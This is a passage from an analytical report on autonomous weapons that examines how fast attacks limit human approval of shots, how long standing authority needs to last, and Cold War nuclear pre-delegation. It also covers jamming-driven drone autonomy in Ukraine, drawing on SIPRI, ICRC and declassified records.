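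The three dimensions can vary separately, but in practice they are related. In this small group, the weapons that fire fastest without approval have narrow target lists and a crew close by. The best evidence that the dimensions can vary separately comes from changes within a single weapon or family, because weapons of different kinds, such as a mine and a tank's defences, differ in so many other ways. The Harpy NG can search for much longer than the Harpy, but it does not attack a wider class of targets in its autonomous mode. Phalanx gained new targets, while its operators kept closer control over shots at them.

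A table of the limits commanders actually set would be more useful, but armed forces rarely publish them. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little information on air defence systems' rules of engagement to compare them in detail. They also report that active protection systems rank targets by classified criteria. They looked for at least three independent sources on each weapon, but often had to rely on material such as company websites and press reports, which they graded for reliability.

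We cannot infer how a weapon's owner uses it in war from its most autonomous mode. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a relative of the Harpy, in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016. The Harop can attack on its own, but Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in the loop.

### Two accounts of wider practice

Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset covered 381 military systems as of April 2017, of which 175 were armed. In 154 of the 381, autonomy supported at least part of the targeting process. Those 154 break down as follows:

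- 49 could engage targets without a human's direct involvement.
- 50 left the decision to engage to a human.
- 31 helped a human to decide, but the researchers could not establish whether they could also engage on their own.
- 24 were surveillance systems, all but one of them known to be unarmed.

Most of the 49 systems defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. They generally had a human supervisor, and their users relied on the autonomous mode only when a person would have been too slow. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences of some kind, far more than the 30 or so that Scharre and Horowitz had counted two years earlier. The difference may be because SIPRI included semi-automatic systems.

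Loitering weapons were the only offensive weapons Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of that could find and attack targets on their own. Only four operational models could do this, all Israeli, and three of them also had a human-in-the-loop mode. Humans set the loitering time, the area and the category of target in advance.

The survey concentrated on 12 large arms-producing countries and left out guided munitions, which the researchers took to include encapsulated torpedo mines.

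In October 2025 the ICRC gave a similar account of current practice, saying that the weapons are used mostly against military targets and that humans supervise almost all of them. It added that many are fixed in place, and that most operate only where there are no civilians or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Armed forces have used mines with far less restraint.

The ICRC gives no counts, and because it wants a treaty to restrict these weapons, it has a reason to emphasise that armed forces can already work within limits. But its account agrees with what SIPRI found eight years earlier by examining individual systems.

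The ICRC warns that these limits could weaken because of a trend towards more types of target and more situations of use, including "offensive" weapons such as loitering munitions. This trend mainly widens scope. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy also add persistence, but neither change requires a weapon to react faster than Phalanx or Trophy already does.

### The missing combinations

Neither account describes a weapon in service that reacts within a second, operates for months without renewed approval, and attacks many kinds of target over a wide area. They also don't describe one that searches a large region for people while no human supervises it.

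Part of the explanation is physical. A missile that flies as fast as HARM cannot also stay airborne for hours, and a mine can wait for months largely because it does not move.

Recognising targets is another obstacle. In 2017, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, most recognition software could identify only large and distinctive military objects, such as tanks, aircraft, submarines and radars. False detections rose sharply in bad weather or against a cluttered background. A fairly simple sensor can pick out a radar by its transmissions or a missile by its speed, but a parked lorry is much harder to classify.

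Some of the gaps, however, result from choices. The United States had a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s. It also spent years on LOCAAS, a small loitering munition meant to hunt for tanks, and cancelled it in 2007. Germany and Britain dropped autonomous loitering weapons of their own. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite cost and technical problems, but also controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

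Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search for armoured vehicles and choose a target without human input after launch. It reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. An operator can also guide it with a laser. Before firing, the operator assigns it a search area and has to judge whether friendly forces or civilians might be inside. Brimstone attacks much the same type of target as LOCAAS, but it cannot loiter.

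Image recognition has improved greatly since 2017, so the technical case for restricting such weapons to radars and missiles has weakened. But the Air Force reportedly objected to losing control of LOCAAS after launch, and better recognition does not address that objection.

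## When does a fast attack leave no time to approve each shot?

Users of automatic air defences usually let them fire without waiting for approval because a human would be too slow. Anyone who knows a few distances and times can work out whether that is true of a particular attack.

### The decision window

The decision window is the time left for a human decision once the defence has allowed for everything else it has to do. A radar needs time to detect a missile and track it, and an interceptor needs time to fly out and meet it. So:

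decision window = warning time − detection and tracking time − interceptor flight time

The warning time here runs from when the missile comes into view until it reaches the point where the defender wants to hit it, which must be some distance from the ship.

Anti-ship missiles often fly a few metres above the sea, so that the curve of the Earth hides them for most of their journey. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see one is roughly:

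distance in km = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

Both heights are in metres, and the factor of 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere slightly bends radar waves. For a radar 25 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (5 + 2.24), or about 30 km.

Suppose the defender wants to hit the missile 5 km from the ship. Detection and tracking take 10 seconds, and the interceptor takes 5 seconds to fly 5 km. These figures are illustrative. The missile travels 25 km between coming into view and being hit. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, that takes about 83 seconds, which leaves a decision window of 68 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, it takes 25 seconds, which leaves a window of 10 seconds.

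The faster missile flies at a little over three times the speed of the slower one, but it cuts the window to about a seventh because tracking and interceptor flight still take 15 seconds. Flying lower also shortens the window. At a height of 2 metres, a missile stays hidden until it is about 26 km away, which leaves a window of about 6 seconds for the faster one.

If an officer needs 10 seconds to approve a shot, the ship in this example has time to wait for approval against a single missile flying at up to 1,000 metres a second. Between that speed and about 1,670 metres a second, the ship can hit the missile at 5 km only if it fires without approval. Above 1,670 metres a second, the interceptor arrives too late even without waiting for approval. Giving the weapon more authority doesn't help at those speeds, and the ship needs earlier warning, quicker tracking, a faster interceptor or a gun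 that works at closer range.

The time available to respond depends on how far away a weapon is detected as well as on its speed. In *An Operator’s View on the Hypersonic Threat*, Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson (2025), both officers at the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), warn that hypersonic weapons can reduce an engagement to seconds. These weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound. But one gliding at 20 km altitude would rise above the example ship's horizon when it was still about 600 km away. The radar's range or the weapon's manoeuvres would then limit the warning more than the horizon did.

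The calculation also allows for only one shot. A captain might want to intercept the missile at 10 km, to leave time for a second attempt if the first missed. If the interceptor took 10 seconds to reach that distance, the captain would have 47 seconds to approve the first shot against the slower missile and none against the faster one. The captain could still approve the later shot at 5 km against the faster missile, but would have no second chance if it missed.

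### Eight missiles at once

One officer who needs 10 seconds per approval can approve shots at six of the slower missiles in the 68 seconds available. The seventh approval would come at 70 seconds, two seconds too late. If eight missiles arrive together, two get through because the officer has not approved shots at them, although any one of the eight would have been easy to deal with alone. If the missiles travel at 1,000 metres a second, the officer has time to approve only one shot.

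More generally, approving each shot separately works against simultaneous missiles only if:

missiles per officer × seconds per approval ≤ decision window

Two officers who divided the screen could approve the shots against all eight slower missiles in 40 seconds. Against eight of the faster missiles, the ship would need eight officers, each handling a different missile and finishing at the last possible moment.

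The attacker also has to coordinate the arrivals closely. If the eight slower missiles came into view at equal intervals over 12 seconds, the deadline for the last would be 80 seconds after the first window opened, and a single officer would barely keep up. An attacker who can't time the missiles to within a few seconds may need many more of them.

False targets can also use up the officer's time. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* describes the American MALD-J, a small aircraft that flies through enemy territory giving off decoy signals and jamming radars. If an officer spent a minute approving shots at six convincing decoys, the attacker would need only one real missile behind them to get through the defence. A machine that fired at everything would react in time, but it would waste interceptors on the decoys.

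Without human approval of each shot, a defence can handle more missiles, but only until it reaches another limit. That limit can be high. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Russian S-400 can engage more than 36 targets at once, and one officer would need six minutes to approve 36 shots at 10 seconds each. But interceptors also miss. Suppose each has an 80 per cent chance of a hit and the ship fires one at each missile it engages. With separate approvals, the ship engages six of the eight slower missiles and on average 3.2 get through, compared with 1.6 if it engages all eight without approvals. Automation halves the expected number of hits, a large benefit, but does not make the ship safe.

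Scharre concludes that defenders could not feasibly keep a human in the loop on target selection against most time-critical saturation attacks, and US policy makes an exception for such attacks. The arithmetic supports this conclusion if "in the loop" means deciding separately about each missile, but the phrase can also mean something else.

### One approval for the whole raid

An officer can review eight tracks on a screen and approve shots at all of them together. If that takes 10 seconds, the slower raid leaves 58 seconds to spare. The faster raid leaves just enough time for one 10-second approval, whether it has eight missiles or eighty.

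Armed forces already choose some targets as groups. Scharre's example is the American sensor fuzed weapon, which scatters small heat-seeking munitions over a group of vehicles. The pilot who releases it picks the group but not which munition hits which vehicle, and the US Department of Defense still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. Scharre argues that if the pilot released the same weapon blindly over an area, it would select its own targets.

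The same distinction applies to the raid. An officer who approves shots at eight visible tracks has chosen those targets, but if the approval also covers whatever else appears from the north, the officer has only described any others. Firing at a ninth missile that appeared a minute later would require either another approval or existing authority broad enough to cover it.

Under group approval, the officer cannot examine each target separately. Ten seconds for eight tracks leaves 1.25 seconds each, too little to check every object's altitude, route and identification signal, so the officer has to judge by what the tracks have in common. Eight objects flying just above the waves at the same speed and converging on a warship are almost certainly missiles, and examining them one by one would add little. The risk is that the group includes something else, such as a damaged friendly aircraft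 flying home low and on the same bearing. A single approval would release a shot at that aircraft too, even though a separate check might have identified it.

One officer has to approve shots one at a time, but a machine can run any number of delays at once. With a veto, the ship could therefore hold its fire for 60 seconds on all eight slower missiles while the officer examined as many as possible, then shoot at everything the officer had not vetoed. At 10 seconds each, the officer would still examine only six. The ship would fire at the two unexamined objects, whereas if each shot needed approval, two unexamined missiles would reach the ship. The veto is safer for the crew but more dangerous for anyone flying nearby.

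JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* favours active consent because it keeps people involved. People who supervise automation tend to use as little mental effort as they can and to assume that the machine's analysis is better than their own. The article makes an exception for situations where almost no time is left.

### How long people take to decide

The 10 seconds per approval is an assumption. The closest experimental comparison is *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025), in which volunteers labeled moving objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or non-hostile. They clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude, origin and other details, then checked these against a decision tree. In preliminary trials this took 9 to 15 seconds per object.

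In the main experiment, each two-minute round contained 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and the computer randomly labelled any the person had not labelled. The results were close to those of a simple model in which a person takes 12 seconds per object and so finishes ten per round. Under this model, going from ten objects to fifteen reduces the share of hostile objects labelled correctly from 87 per cent to about 75, and raises the share of harmless objects labelled hostile from under 5 per cent to about 20.

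The officer in the example could approve shots at seven of the slower missiles at 9 seconds per decision, five at 12 seconds and four at 15 seconds. Eight would be too many at any of these decision times. The volunteers were members of the public, and trained operators might be quicker. But Kaza and colleagues discarded data from 10 of the 28 participants because they had completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, so the results describe the more productive volunteers.

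In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) studied a task closer to command. They asked 25 students, most with military training, to protect a simulated convoy with drones and air strikes, and interrupted them with other work. After returning to the screen, participants took a median of 4 seconds to make their first decision when there was only one sensible course, such as halting the convoy before it entered a threatened area. The median was 11 seconds when several courses were open and one was best. With an aid that highlighted events they had not looked at, the medians were 5 and 7 seconds, but neither difference was statistically significant.

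Accepting or rejecting a machine's proposal can be faster. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) found that drivers needed no more than 3.5 seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion from an automated car. At that rate, one officer could approve shots at 19 of the slower missiles, or two of the faster ones. So the number of missiles needed to overwhelm an officer depends heavily on what the officer has to do. People who disagree about whether human approval is feasible may have different kinds of approval in mind, with one side thinking of checking the evidence and the other of pressing a button.

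Far more research exists on drivers who have to take back control from an automated car. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them in simulators. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer, and drivers who had already been through one takeover were about a second faster at the next.

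Braking or turning a wheel is simpler than deciding whether a radar track is an enemy, so the drivers' times are better read as a lower limit for an officer than as an estimate. Zhang and colleagues also point out that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, so some of the slow times reflect a lack of hurry and don't prove that the driver couldn't have reacted sooner.

An average response time doesn't show the slow responses that would matter most to a ship. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take control when the takeover wasn't urgent. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and warn against designing for the average driver, because a fair number of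 people need much longer. An officer who usually approves a shot in 8 seconds but occasionally takes 20 will usually meet a 10-second window, but the missile will hit on the occasions when approval comes too late.

Liang and colleagues found shorter times on real roads, averaging 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars allowed even less time, warning their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. The drivers were formally responsible for taking over but had almost no chance of doing so in response to the warning. An operator with half a second to veto a weapon's shot would be in the same position.

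More time does not guarantee a good decision either. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. As Boulanin and Verbruggen recount, the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, believed it was a combat aircraft descending towards them. People can also err by trusting a machine too much, though training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point a target identification task, then let them change their answers after advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets over-relied on the algorithm less than comparable members of the public did. However, the study was a survey, so it did not test how cadets would decide under fire.

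### Rockets fired at vehicles

A rocket flying at 300 metres a second hits a target 100 metres away in a third of a second. Drivers take 2.25 seconds on average to respond to an emergency, and in that time the rocket would travel 675 metres. Even at 0.69 seconds, the fastest average that Zhang and colleagues found, it would travel more than 200 metres before anyone touched a control, and the defence would still need time to act.

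Extra operators and group approvals worked for the ship, but neither helps here because there is not enough time for even one approval. The crew can only decide beforehand whether to switch the protection system on. ARI says that physics, not military doctrine, sets the time available for such systems and for defences that shoot down shells and mortar rounds.

An army can, however, choose not to intercept rockets at all. The United States pioneered active protection systems but evidently judged for decades that its vehicles could manage without them. When Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017, it had never formally acquired or fielded one. Its armed forces were worried about the extremely short reaction times, the systems' vulnerability to countermeasures and the danger to civilians and friendly troops nearby. By the time they wrote, the country had begun to speed up acquisition, probably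 because anti-tank weapons were spreading and because of Russian military activity in Eastern Europe.

### Other ways to survive a fast attack

**Earlier warning** adds directly to the decision window. An aircraft flying at 3,000 metres could detect a missile 5 metres above the sea from about 235 km, if its radar were powerful enough and could distinguish the missile from the waves. If the aircraft sent the missile's track to the ship in the example, the window against the faster missile would grow from 10 seconds to about three and a half minutes, enough to approve 21 shots one at a time. Doubling the height of the ship's own radar to 50 metres would add only about 8 seconds.

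The aircraft has to be in the air with its sensors pointed the right way when the attack comes, and the enemy will probably try to shoot it down. It also helps less against a missile launched from close by. Against hypersonic weapons, Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson want NATO to put more sensors in space.

**Quicker machinery around the human** has a similar effect. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Rapier, a British air defence missile, took 6 seconds from detecting a target to launch. If the example ship could cut its detection and tracking time from 10 seconds to 6, the officer facing the faster missile would have 14 seconds to decide instead of 10. Computers can also help with the decision. The Royal Australian Air Force describes a US Air Force experiment, DASH 2, in which AI produced more recommendations for managing a battle, faster and with comparable accuracy, while the operators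 kept the final judgement. Such recommendations no longer help when the time left is shorter than a person needs to understand them.

**Layered defence** lets humans approve shots at long range and leaves only the missiles that get through to an automatic gun at close range. If the outer layer stops six of eight missiles, the gun faces two. But the outer layer depends more on early warning than the gun does. If the ship relies on its own radar and an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target 20 km away, humans have about 3 seconds to approve a shot at the slower missile and no time to approve one at the faster missile.

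The outer layer can also run out of ammunition. Autonomy Global's *Flex, Scale and Repeat* describes American F-15E crews who used up all their missiles in one night while defending coalition partners against a mass air attack. Quicker approval would not have fixed the shortage.

**Decoys** can draw a missile away from the ship. Launching one may still require a machine's reaction speed, but a decoy launched by mistake is unlikely to hurt anybody, so a commander can delegate the launch with much less worry than a shot. Decoys are less useful against missiles that can distinguish them from a ship or that come from several directions at once. A missile that misses one ship may also hit another.

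**Armour** makes a hit survivable and requires no decision. Its main drawback is weight. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that active protection can make vehicles more manoeuvrable and easier to deploy because they need less armour. An army that accepts heavier vehicles can therefore rely less on defences that react at machine speed, at least until the enemy uses a weapon the armour can't stop. Armouring a warship's hull would still leave its radars exposed.

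**Dispersal** limits the damage from any one hit. An air force can spread its planes over many airfields so that eight missiles no longer threaten all of them, but a single ship can't disperse. The air force also has to either defend each airfield or accept leaving some undefended, and Van Wuytswinkel and Anderson warn that NATO cannot defend everywhere.

**Accepting some losses** reduces the number of shots that anyone has to approve. Missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome estimate where a rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. If three of eight incoming rockets will land in empty fields, only five decisions remain, which one officer could make in 50 seconds. The same approach can work when the targets are cheap unmanned boats or spare runways. It is much harder to justify when the target is a ship with hundreds of people aboard, and it does not work against a nuclear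 warhead.

### When is machine speed forced?

A defender has to let a weapon fire without waiting for approval when the incoming weapon must be stopped, a machine can stop it in time, and no practical arrangement of sensors, staff or group approval gives a human long enough to decide. If any of these conditions is missing, firing without approval is only a convenience, or no help if the incoming weapon is too fast even for the machine.

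The table applies this to the rocket and to the example ship, which uses its own radar and has one officer who needs 10 seconds for any approval.

| Attack | Decision window | Approving each shot | One approval for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile at 300 m/s | 68 seconds | Possible | Not needed |
| Eight missiles at 300 m/s | 68 seconds | Six of eight | Possible, with 58 seconds to spare |
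| One missile at 1,000 m/s | 10 seconds | Barely possible | Not needed |
| Eight missiles at 1,000 m/s | 10 seconds | One of eight | Barely possible |
| One missile at 1,300 m/s | About 4 seconds | Impossible | Impossible |
| Rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 m | Less than a third of a second | Impossible | Impossible |

The eight slower missiles do not force the ship to fire without a human decision. They would overwhelm one officer who approves each shot separately, but a second officer, or one approval for the whole raid, would solve the problem. This case is the most likely to mislead, because a navy could fairly say that its crew was overwhelmed. The missile travelling at 1,300 metres a second does force the ship to fire without a human decision, unless another ship or an aircraft has seen it first.

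The cases at 1,000 metres a second are harder to classify. A 10-second window is long enough for a 10-second approval only if the officer is already at the screen, understands the picture at once and is never slower than expected. The experiments suggest that officers can't be relied on to meet these conditions. A prudent captain would assume, probably correctly, that such an attack leaves no time to approve each shot.

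The five-second minimum that ARI proposes makes roughly the same distinction. It would apply to lethal action against people or platforms when time is not critical, and commanders could waive it for operational need. It would exempt the interception of incoming weapons, where the share of the available time taken up by a delay varies widely. Five seconds is a small part of a 68-second window, half of a 10-second one and more than the whole of a 4-second one.

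Convenience can still have military value. A defence that fires at once gets more chances to shoot again after a miss, needs fewer trained officers on watch and is not slowed by fatigue. A captain may reasonably want these advantages even with a minute to spare, but is then weighing them against the risk of hitting the wrong thing, not being forced by the enemy's speed to skip approval.

A shortage of time may also result from decisions made years earlier. If a ship meets a fast missile without a radar aircraft overhead, its captain has no real choice but to let the ship's weapons fire immediately. The navy could have avoided this by buying the aircraft or by not sending the ship out without one. Its decision may still have been sensible, since radar aircraft are expensive and an enemy can respond to them with even faster missiles.

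## Does a fast adversary require authority that lasts longer?

A ship that could meet a fast missile at any hour needs a gun that is ready at every hour, but it doesn't need a standing authority to fire with no end date. The gun can stay ready all day on authority that never lasts more than four hours, as long as somebody renews each grant before it runs out. Persistence is the length of each grant, so it can be short even when there are no gaps between grants.

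### Ready all day on short grants

Suppose an officer spends 30 seconds every four hours checking the surroundings and renewing the gun's authority. The six daily renewals take three minutes, or about 0.2 per cent of an officer's time, and the gun reacts as fast as it would on a grant lasting a year. Renewing every 20 minutes, the length of the captain's original grant, would take 2.5 per cent. Thirty seconds is long enough to ask whether a friendly helicopter is due back, but probably not to reconsider whether the gun should be on. A five-minute review every four hours would take about 2 per cent.

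The trouble comes when nobody can renew. The radio link may fail, the weapon may be out of range, or the only qualified officer may be asleep or dead. A grant has to outlast any such interruption. In the worst case, the interruption begins just before a renewal is due, when part of the grant has already run. So:

length of grant ≥ time between renewals + longest interruption

If an officer renews a four-hour grant every three hours, it always has at least an hour left, which covers an interruption of up to an hour. If contact might fail for 12 hours, the grant would have to last 15 hours with the same renewal schedule.

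This formula does not include the speed of the attack. Speed could matter indirectly if a raid kept the crew too busy to renew the authority, but a faster raid ends sooner. Even the slower missiles in the earlier example reached the point of interception within 83 seconds of coming into view, so an hour's margin is ample.

Poor communications, distance and thin staffing lengthen the interruption much more than an adversary's speed does. An underwater vehicle that surfaces once a day to use its radio is out of contact for about 24 hours at a time, however fast its adversary is. A coastal battery with one qualified officer has a gap every night, which a second officer would close. A navy may reasonably decide that relays and extra officers cost too much and accept longer grants of authority instead, but its reason is then cost, not the adversary's speed.

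### How an enemy could exploit short grants

The most obvious objection to short grants is surprise. The defender does not know when the attack will come, so the authority must already be in force when it does. An unbroken chain of short grants meets that requirement, but officers will sometimes forget to renew. If they miss one renewal in a thousand, a gun with six renewals a day will lose its authority about once every 167 days, and a gun with 72 a day about once a fortnight. If each lapse lasts ten minutes before anyone notices, even the gun with 72 renewals a day is without authority for only about 0.05 per cent of the time. An alarm before each expiry would reduce that further. The remaining risk is a good reason not to make grants shorter than the situation needs.

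Successive waves of missiles might leave no pause for review. Suppose eight missiles arrive every five minutes for six hours. If the gun fires without waiting for approval, the officer isn't busy approving shots and can find 30 seconds to renew the grant of authority, or a colleague can. But an officer under continuous attack is likely to press the button without thinking, which defeats the purpose of the review even though it keeps the gun firing. A captain could avoid this by ordering that a grant which expires during a raid continues until ten minutes after the last engagement, up to a fixed maximum. That lengthens the grant, which partly supports the case for longer authority. However, the length of the battle depends on how many missiles the enemy has and how it spaces them, not on how fast they fly.

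An enemy who knows when the authority expires might plan to attack at that moment. If the officer always renews early, the enemy would first have to block the renewal, for instance by jamming the link just before the renewal was due and keeping it jammed until the authority ran out. With the four-hour grant renewed every three hours, that would take more than an hour of successful jamming. The defender can also choose what happens on expiry. A gun on a crewed ship could go back to needing approval for each shot instead of switching off, but this wouldn't work for a weapon out of contact, because nobody could give the approval.

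The hardest case is an attack that destroys the command posts at the outset. The people who should renew the authority are dead or cut off, and the interruption has no obvious end, so no practical margin is certain to be long enough. Governments have faced this problem with nuclear weapons.

### Eisenhower's advance authority to use nuclear weapons

From 1956, American presidents secretly authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies without a presidential order, a practice historians call pre-delegation. It is not an exact parallel for delegating to a machine, because the commanders could still judge the situation before they acted. But the declassified papers show how much authority leaders thought they had to hand over in advance, for how long and why.

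Dwight Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons in air defence in April 1956. James Lay's 1958 analysis for the White House, *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, recorded that this authority covered American territory and the coastal air defence zones and was still in effect. In May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation that also covered responses to attacks from the sea or on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Lay noted that it could not take effect until the President had approved detailed instructions.

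Eisenhower's instructions giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons did not reach them until late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The recipients included the heads of the European and Atlantic commands and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. Eisenhower had tried to keep the authority at a high level. At a meeting in June 1958, he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might need "greater delegation" (Burr, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, 2001).

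#### Short warning or lost command?

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020), in *“Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons” (Draft)*, reproduces a draft from February 1957 that would let a commander act in two separate situations: when "unable to obtain a decision by the President", and when time and circumstances did not permit such a decision. A president might be unreachable for days, or might be reachable by telephone when the bombers were only two minutes away.

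In the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), national security adviser McGeorge Bundy explained to President Lyndon Johnson which reason applied to which emergency.

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | When they could act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Military targets in the air or at sea | If the delay in contacting the President would make it impossible to stop the attack |
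| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | If the delay in contacting the President would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the US that calls for retaliation | The Soviet Union | After every effort to contact the President |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | After every effort to contact the President that was consistent with preserving the command |

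Short warning was therefore enough to justify defensive shots at bombers and submarines, a use that the National Security Archive calls "almost automatic". Retaliation depended mainly on lost contact. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS), the heads of the American armed services, told Strategic Air Command that the delegation was necessary because "communications may be disrupted by an attack". The JCS instructions for the Atlantic Command were stricter. The commander had to try all available means of communication and establish that communication was impossible before assuming that the United States had been attacked. If the commander retaliated, the bomber crews had to know that they might be recalled before they reached their targets.

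Some officials did not separate the two reasons. The day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961, Eisenhower's staff secretary showed Kennedy the advance authorisations. According to *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020), their purpose was to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise". That phrase could refer to having too little warning, to the president being killed, or to both.

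Administrative delays, which did not depend on the speed of Soviet bombers, also contributed to the shortage of time. In a letter to Eisenhower, the Department of Defense (1956) warned of possible "serious delays" in authorising the transfer of atomic weapons from the civilian agency that held them to the armed forces. An exercise in June 1955 had revealed the problem, even though officials were working normally and no attack was under way. The transfer did not give anyone permission to use the weapons, so this is only indirect evidence about pre-delegation.

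#### How long the authority lasted

The standing instructions lasted for years. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that in late 1968 the Pentagon was still reminding commanders of the air defence authority in effect since 1956. Kennedy let the 1959 instructions stand, and in March 1964 Johnson approved an updated version that was "basically the same". The National Security Archive cites studies by the analyst Bruce Blair indicating that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s. The declassified passages contain no expiry date, although much of the text remains secret.

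However, the JCS said that once a commander began to act under the instructions, the authority was "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President". This is close to what the formula for renewals requires, because the authority to act alone lasted as long as the interruption in communication and ended when somebody could renew or withdraw it.

Short warning explains why the air defence authority had to exist before any bombers appeared, but not why it lasted 12 years. In peacetime the President could reach the commanders on any day, so the speed of Soviet bombers did not prevent him from renewing the authority every month, though secrecy and convenience may have been reasons not to.

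Speed did matter in one way. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower wanted top commanders to be able to respond quickly if an attack on Washington killed the President. A faster weapon leaves a president less time to escape, give an order or hand over to someone else, so a fast first strike can interrupt presidential command when a slow one would not. This is probably the best argument that a fast enemy forces a defender to grant longer authority.

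How long the interruption lasts depends on who has survived, and on whether they can prove who they are and reach the forces. A government can shorten it by naming more people who can take the decision. Burr describes notes of a meeting that Johnson held in March 1964, in which the power passes from an unreachable president to the vice president and then to the secretary of defense. (The notes omit the Speaker of the House, who was next in line because there was no vice president at the time.) Each extra person makes it more likely that someone can renew the authority, without making any single grant longer.

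#### What happened to the old instructions

The long-standing authority became dangerous as the Soviet Union gained the ability to retaliate on a huge scale. Until October 1968, if the President died or disappeared during an attack, the instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. According to Burr, this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country responsible, and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser Walt Rostow said of the old policy, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

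Regular renewal might have caught the problem sooner, but it's hard to be sure, because people can renew a grant without reconsidering it. Johnson had approved the instructions only four years earlier. Bundy had warned Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the President might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, worried in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that pre-delegation was not in the country's interest. Yet McNamara recommended the updated instructions in March 1964.

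### Jamming in Ukraine

Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have fought much of their war with drones that an operator steers by radio. Jamming can cut the radio link before the drone reaches its target, so both sides have responded with software that finishes the attack without the link.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. The range at which a drone's software could recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. Humans still decided what to attack, but autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A mission that once used up eight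 or nine drones often needed only one or two.

Over these distances, a drone operates independently only very briefly. At an assumed speed of 20 to 30 metres a second, it takes 33 to 50 seconds to cover 1 km and no more than 100 seconds to cover 2 km. If the operator has already picked out a particular vehicle, the grant of authority covers one object for about a minute. A small increase in persistence therefore brought a large military benefit. By the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because it only locks on to a target that a human has chosen.

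Ukraine moved towards autonomous drones mainly because they can lose the link to their operators, and jamming can be just as effective against a slow drone as against a fast one. NDTV's *Ukraine Bets on Battlefield AI as the Race for Weapons Autonomy Intensifies* puts the ability to keep operating under heavy electronic warfare at the centre of the race, although it also carries an Associated Press interview in which the head of Ukraine's new defence AI centre says, "We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making". *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko's (2025) study for the Institute for the Study of War, also lists getting around jamming among the benefits, along with less reliance on human operators, which helps because Ukraine is short of soldiers.

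Drones have continued to make short independent flights. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, a June report for a Norwegian engineering magazine, Valle (2026) described drones that people flew by hand until neural networks took over the last part of the approach. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them was plausible within a few years.

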